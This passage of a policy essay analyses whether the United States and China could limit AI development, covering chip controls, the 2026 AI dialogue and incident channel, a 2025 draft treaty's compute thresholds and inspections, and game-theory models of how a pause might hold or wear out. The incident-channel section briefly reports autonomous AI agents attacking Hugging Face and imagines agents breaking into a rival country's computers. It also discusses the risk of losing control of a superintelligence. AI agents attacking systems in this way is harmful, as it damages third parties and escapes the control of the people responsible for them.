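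Amodei and Anthropic have also argued for years that democracies must stay ahead of China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of leading American models at lower cost. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this made chip controls even more "existentially important". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic made the same case in a paper on how the competition might look in 2028. Triolo contrasts this position with Amodei's 2017 warning that a US–Chinese race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

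Restraint is compatible with staying ahead as long as the delay is shorter than the lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to make AI safe. With a 12-month lead, American companies could use six months for safety work and still be six months ahead. But they could do this only once or twice before they had to choose between restraint and staying ahead.

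China would see the same proposal differently, because it would have to accept the chip controls that keep it behind and trust the United States to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's plan partly for this reason. They doubt that China would wait, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would use its lead for safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports export controls, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to an earlier Amodei essay, he writes that he thinks Amodei's aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely.

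Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors. But in September 2025 it gave up customers by ending service to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities anywhere in the world, which suggests that its concern about China is more than a way to protect its business.

### Companies would compete anyway

American companies would have strong reasons to build more capable AI even if China had no AI, because they compete with each other for customers and investors. Profit would have the same effect as the grievances in Richardson's equations, which keep a state arming whatever its rival does. The two states in the earlier example settled at 20 each, and would still have settled at 10 each if neither had reacted to the other. Reassurance between governments might therefore slow AI development considerably without stopping it.

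A commercial decision can look like a strategic one from abroad. DeepSeek reportedly trained its best-known model for under $6 million and let anyone download it. Nvidia then lost about $589 billion in market value in a single day. Dodge and Hochberg treat such releases as a Chinese attempt to damage the economics of leading American companies. But a young company seeking users and a reputation might have done the same. Soviet design bureaus similarly built missiles partly to stay in business.

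Companies also influence what governments fear. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign dangers. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

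The industry is divided over China, however. Nvidia makes money by selling chips, and Huang was the most prominent opponent of restricting their sale to China. Companies that build AI models, such as Anthropic, gain from controls that hold back their Chinese competitors. The companies will keep developing AI whether or not chip sales are restricted.

### Which observations would separate the explanations?

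The evidence that American leaders want to stay ahead in AI is stronger than the evidence about what Chinese leaders want, partly because American officials and companies argue in public. The gap in evidence may therefore reflect American openness as much as any difference in motives.

| What to watch | If a side mainly wants security | If it wants an advantage | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
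| China gets more advanced chips | It continues to favour applications | It puts them into training the most capable models | Washington has allowed some H200 sales but is now restricting rented chips |
| The United States slows its most advanced work | China slows too, or seeks an agreement | China speeds up to overtake | The Trump administration has resisted slowing down for fear of losing ground |
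| China falls further behind | The United States feels able to slow down | The United States tries to widen the gap | Trump says the United States is ahead and will stay there |
| One side offers equal limits that both can check | The other negotiates seriously | The other insists on being ahead | China supports international rules in general terms; American leaders promise to keep their lead |

China's total spending on AI would not settle the question, because a company can use the same chips to run a factory or to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, but that figure does not show how much will go into frontier training. American announcements are no easier to interpret. OpenAI and its partners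 announced a $500 billion programme of data centres in January 2025, but Dodge and Hochberg report that actual spending has fallen well behind. The share of China's best chips that goes into its largest training runs would be a better guide, but Rendall and colleagues rely on public statements and conduct instead.

Commercial motives complicate these tests. If China fell behind and American companies kept developing AI at full speed, the companies might only be competing with each other. Researchers would have to look at whether the US government tried to restrain the companies or urged them on to learn what it wanted.

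Nobody has yet tested how China would respond to real American restraint. Allowing H200 sales was not such a test, because it gave China more computing power without slowing American development. The clearest example of mutual restraint is the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people must always control nuclear weapons. It shows that the two governments can agree on a shared danger, but it is a weak signal of good intentions unless one of them had badly wanted to let AI decide whether to launch.

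## Can the United States and China limit AI development?

The United States and China have not agreed on any limit to how capable AI may become. In 2026 they agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of dangerous incidents and, according to Washington, to keep people involved in major military decisions. These commitments require much less of each country than a limit on development would.

### What the two governments have agreed

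Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI between their governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups.

When Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September, the American side announced a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. The White House said a new AI dialogue between the two countries would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.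 Officials had not settled the details of the incident channel when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

Bessent described the main AI result of the Shenzhen meeting on television the next day. He said the two leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry referred to keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's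 *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance. A commander who approves a list of targets in the morning might count as "involved" in everything a machine does that day. Satellites cannot show whether a person approved a strike, so for now the military rule depends on trust. The rule also leaves both armed forces free to adopt AI. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the United States announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

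After Shenzhen, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both countries wanted moderate safety rules. At the same summit he said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

### What talking can achieve

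An incident channel is most useful if the main danger is misunderstanding. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo suggests that a likely reason to use it would be that one country's AI agent, a program that acts on its own, had broken into the other's computers. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If American agents did the same to a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have only hours to decide whether it was under attack, and a prompt warning from Washington could prevent a dangerous mistake.

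A government can send such a warning only if it knows about the incident. Triolo points out that both countries would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident, so the other side would want evidence as well as an explanation.

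Reporting incidents also reveals weaknesses. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former American officials' argument that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for Washington to talk, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say little. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty with arms inspections. Triolo expects the channel to last only if it protects sensitive information.

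The talks don't require either side to give up any capability, so they don't show whether either would accept a limit. Bessent says the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks China is near enough to the American level to believe it can catch up.

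### What inspectors could count

A limit on AI development must apply to something outsiders can measure. Nuclear negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. A trained AI model is a computer file that someone can copy in minutes and hide on a few disks. But training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make and which use a lot of electricity. Most proposals therefore start with computing power.

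In 2023 the researcher Mauricio Baker studied what the designers of AI treaties could learn from nuclear verification. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the difficulties of checking AI development on large numbers of chips would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Governments would first need ways to check chips without exposing secrets. He also recommended that governments start with an incomplete inspection system whose gaps they could close quickly once they had the political will.

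Since then, researchers have produced more detailed plans, but governments have not built the inspection system. The most complete plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think the technology for checking chips remotely is still at an early stage. An owner could defeat some of it by refusing to update a chip's software. They therefore want inspectors to have physical access at first.

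| What a treaty could limit | How inspectors could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory records, sales records, searches for existing stocks | Chips that owners hid or smuggled before tracking began |
| Data centres | Electricity use, intelligence, visits | Many small sites |
| Training runs | Access to the chips, approval of large runs in advance | Better methods that need less compute |
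| Research | Interviews, whistleblowers, lists of approved methods | A small team working in secret |

### The draft treaty of 2025

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would have covered some 2025 models that were not at the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could still use existing models under the treaty.

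The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its peak rate in a common number format, 16 chips would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Someone could try to cheat by linking 100 such groups to finish a banned run in two weeks, but slow connections would make this harder, and 1,600 missing chips would be easier to notice than 16.

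The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each could run its own checks. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, because neither government would believe the other's declaration. Countries that did not join would face export controls and sanctions, and members could go further to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problems of controlling AI.

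The treaty would have to cover more than two countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits on everyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

They accept that under their treaty the United States would give up its lead and secrets could leak, and that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign it. They propose to start with confidence-building and transparency and add the rest in stages. The 2026 talks fit the first of these stages, but they could just as easily go no further.

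### Can software make the limits useless?

Counting chips would leave out the methods that make each chip more productive. SALT I had a similar gap because it limited launchers but not MIRVs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall to a twenty-seventh in three years, and the 16 hidden chips that once needed four years to match a banned training run could do it in less than two months.

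One remedy is to lower the thresholds every year, but eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues reject this as unworkable and wrong. They instead propose banning research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or help people evade inspection. They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

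The ban on research is the weakest part of the plan. A government determined to cheat could choose loyal researchers and keep them away from inspectors, as the Soviet Union did for years with its biological weapons. Scher and colleagues could reply that new ideas are of limited use until someone tests them on many chips, which inspectors could find. That reply is convincing as long as training needs a large data centre, but better methods would gradually remove that need. A ban on research would therefore mainly keep the limits on compute effective for longer.

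### How a pause could wear out

A pause could become harder to maintain even without new methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models two countries that stop improving their AI but whose stock of chips keeps growing. The gap between their AI models stays the same, but the later a country cheats, the more chips it has to cheat with and the less time its rival has to respond.

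Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind the leader. The follower makes most of its progress by picking up the leader's ideas and has less to learn as it gets closer, so if the leader stops, it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. A secret effort that begins two years into the pause would then need only 5.7 months to catch up.

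To test whether a country would gain by cheating, Gan values a mutual pause at 2.5 for each country, a successful secret advance at 3.2, an open race at 1.0 and waiting while the rival advances at 0.6. As in the inspection game, a fairly low risk of detection can deter cheating. With these values, a 32 percent risk is enough, because a country that is caught gets only the 1.0 from an open race. But inspectors must detect the cheating before the follower catches up. The less time they have, the more intensive and expensive the monitoring must be to give the same chance of detection.

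| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it will not pay more than that for monitoring. The cost of monitoring passes 1.5 after 18.9 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would do better to race.

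How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. If a country needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. The two countries can extend the agreement to 25.5 months if they also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and can verify this, because a safer pause is worth more to both. Gan wrote the paper partly to test a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for a five-year pause beginning in 2035. On his main assumptions, that pause would need much cheaper monitoring or some other help to last.

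Two countries that are nearly level have even less time. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement to start at the original monitoring cost. If the two are exactly level, the result depends on how long a lead must be to decide the outcome. No agreement is possible at that cost if six months is enough, but if it takes 12, the agreement can last until month 12.4. This counts against the hope that equality will make the United States and China readier to compromise.

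These dates are not reliable forecasts. Gan writes that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. He counts the resources that monitoring would require but leaves out the danger that inspectors will learn secrets. His game also treats falling behind during the pause as a decisive defeat. But in his own simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still reach the most advanced AI first, because the follower could no longer learn from the leader after overtaking it.

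Whatever the exact numbers, if compute keeps growing, a pause that looks stable from outside can become easier to break every month. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. Slower growth should therefore make the agreement last longer, which is an argument for limiting the production of new chips as well as their use.

### A halt out of self-interest

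Both countries might stop without trusting each other if they were afraid enough of what they were building. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by a team of mostly academic philosophers (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), sets out the conditions in which a halt would serve each state's own interests. Several of the team have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a halt.

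In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. Racing raises a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk that the winner loses control of its AI, with ruinous results for everyone. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser therefore gets nothing if W is 1. C is how bad a loss of control would be on the same scale.

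A state will keep to a mutual pause if

C ≥ (W / r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))q − 1

Here r is the risk from racing, q is the chance that the rival wins if both states act alike, and σ is the uncertainty about who, if anyone, can build superintelligence. Suppose the winner takes everything, σ is 0.1, and the states are equal, so q is 0.5. A mutual pause is then stable if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. For a state to pause even while its rival races, this ratio, C, would have to be about 8.9.

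Below 1.6 the states race, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. Between these two figures they are in a stag hunt, in which each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause too. When one state is well ahead, the leader may instead pause out of fear while the follower races to exploit it.

A smaller prize and greater uncertainty both make a mutual pause easier to sustain. If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the pause is stable when C is at least about 0.8. The threshold is also about 0.8 if σ is 0.2, because racing then makes less difference to who wins. But if leaders think the risk of losing control is 5 percent rather than 15, C has to be at least about 2.9.

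Roussel and colleagues show convincingly that a race is not inevitable, but they are less convincing about whether a halt is getting closer. As evidence that governments are becoming more worried, they cite open letters from experts, opinion polls, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit that year. But rising public concern affects this game only if it changes what the two leaders believe, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and called AI "almost completely good" in Shenzhen.

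The model also treats a pause as perfectly safe and leaves out inspections, which the paper acknowledges could make a halt unworkable. Each state in the model chooses only once, whereas a real state would have to keep choosing restraint for years while its rival accumulated more chips.

### When a shared danger is not enough

Shared danger could support an agreement between the United States and China even if neither mutual fear nor mutual trust does. A government that wants to dominate its rival still has a reason to stop developing AI if it thinks it might lose control of its own systems. During the Cold War, each side mostly feared what the other would do with its weapons, but an AI that nobody controls would also threaten the country that built it. Winning the race would not be enough to protect that country.

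But governments can agree that the danger exists and still race. Each may believe that its own engineers are more careful than its rival's. Bessent treats the danger as a reason to go faster. He argues that American laboratories must stay at the frontier because Chinese models are dangerous and the best American models are the best defence against them.

A government may also think that it will face the danger even if it holds back. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if one country races and 40 percent if both do. A country that holds back while its rival races therefore halves the risk to everyone. It still prefers to race, because if it held back and survived, it would have no control over the future. The danger makes a mutual pause more attractive, but each country needs assurance that the other has stopped.

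Extreme danger can also undermine an agreement by making the threat to restart the race less credible. In a harsher version of Gan's example, an immediate race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so a country that discovered cheating would do better to let the cheater win than to restart the race. A potential cheater could work this out, so the threat would not deter it, however good the inspections were. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and an agreement is possible only between then and month 10.4. If an immediate race has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but a pause is worth so much less that the agreement fails almost at once.

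This suggests that the two countries should agree beforehand on a response to cheating that is less dangerous than an all-out race. They could cut off chip supplies, for example, or impose the sanctions in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The penalty would have to hurt the country that cheated without making the other afraid to impose it.

### Companies and everyday uses

Governments owned and controlled nuclear weapons, and few people outside the armed forces had any use for them. Private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to millions of customers. The same chip can help design a drug or a weapon, and it can switch from running existing models to training a new one.

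Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by limiting the size of a training run whatever its purpose. Inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use, which is a narrower question than whether a model is civilian or military. The draft would also allow specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars. But it could work only if military data centres, where each government has most to hide, were also open to inspection.

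Private ownership of AI companies makes limits harder to adopt. In the United States, these companies can lobby against a treaty, and their investors would lose money if it took effect. Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". However, some companies say they race partly because their competitors do, so they might accept a limit that bound all of them more readily than a promise to slow down alone. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that people might not keep control of a superintelligence, and called on researchers to leave the "default path".

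Employees of American companies can also change jobs, talk to journalists and report their employer, which makes a secret project harder to hide in the United States than in China. American negotiators may see this as a reason to demand stricter inspections of China than China would need of the United States. Soviet negotiators had the same kind of advantage when American newspapers reported on American weapons.

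### How decisive would a lead be?

A single hidden AI project might matter much more than a few hidden missiles did under the INF Treaty. If it produced a superintelligence that could disarm the other side, a cheater would gain so much that only near-certain detection could deter it. Some chip owners could also cheat very quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence might make breakout too easy. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. But Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong inspections and the political will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

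An AI lead may not be so decisive. A country with superior AI would still have to find its rival's submarines and mobile missiles before it could attack safely, and a mistake could lead to the destruction of its largest cities. As long as both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons, either may be able to survive being second in AI. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this makes W smaller, which makes a mutual pause easier to keep. The United States and China could therefore help an AI agreement by not threatening each other's second-strike forces, although advances in AI may themselves put those forces at risk.

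### What the leader and the follower would want

The United States has more to give up in a halt, and China has more reason to fear that a halt will leave it permanently behind, so the same limit can suit one and not the other. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that the leader would win a race 73 percent of the time. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader would keep to a mutual pause if losing control were at least 0.4 times as bad as winning would be good. For the follower, the threshold is 2.8 times, because it has more to gain by racing while the leader holds back. The follower may therefore be harder to keep in the agreement, even if it is the one calling for international rules.

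Gan similarly finds that an agreement in his model lasts 18.9 months if the leader would take half of the control in a race, but only 2.9 months if it would take 60 percent. Both models also assume that each side could prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. If American leaders are confident that they can win safely, or Chinese leaders are confident that they can overtake the United States, that assumption fails and better inspection does not help.

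A trade might help to close the gap. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure, for permitted uses, to countries that join an agreement. The United States could, for instance, let China buy better chips for data centres that inspectors could visit. China would get the economic benefits of AI, and the United States would know where the chips were and what they were being used for. A Chinese government that mainly wanted security and growth would find this more attractive than one that wanted to reach superintelligence first.

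But the trade would also make a breakout faster. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months to its catch-up time, and halving the rate at which it picks up the leader's ideas adds 2.9 months. Chip controls and better security at American laboratories would therefore give the United States more time to respond to cheating. But they would also keep China behind, which Beijing objects to, and they encourage China to build its own chips. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while they work on their own chips, though he thinks they are many years behind. The United States would need China's cooperation to trace chips that come from Chinese factories instead of American suppliers.
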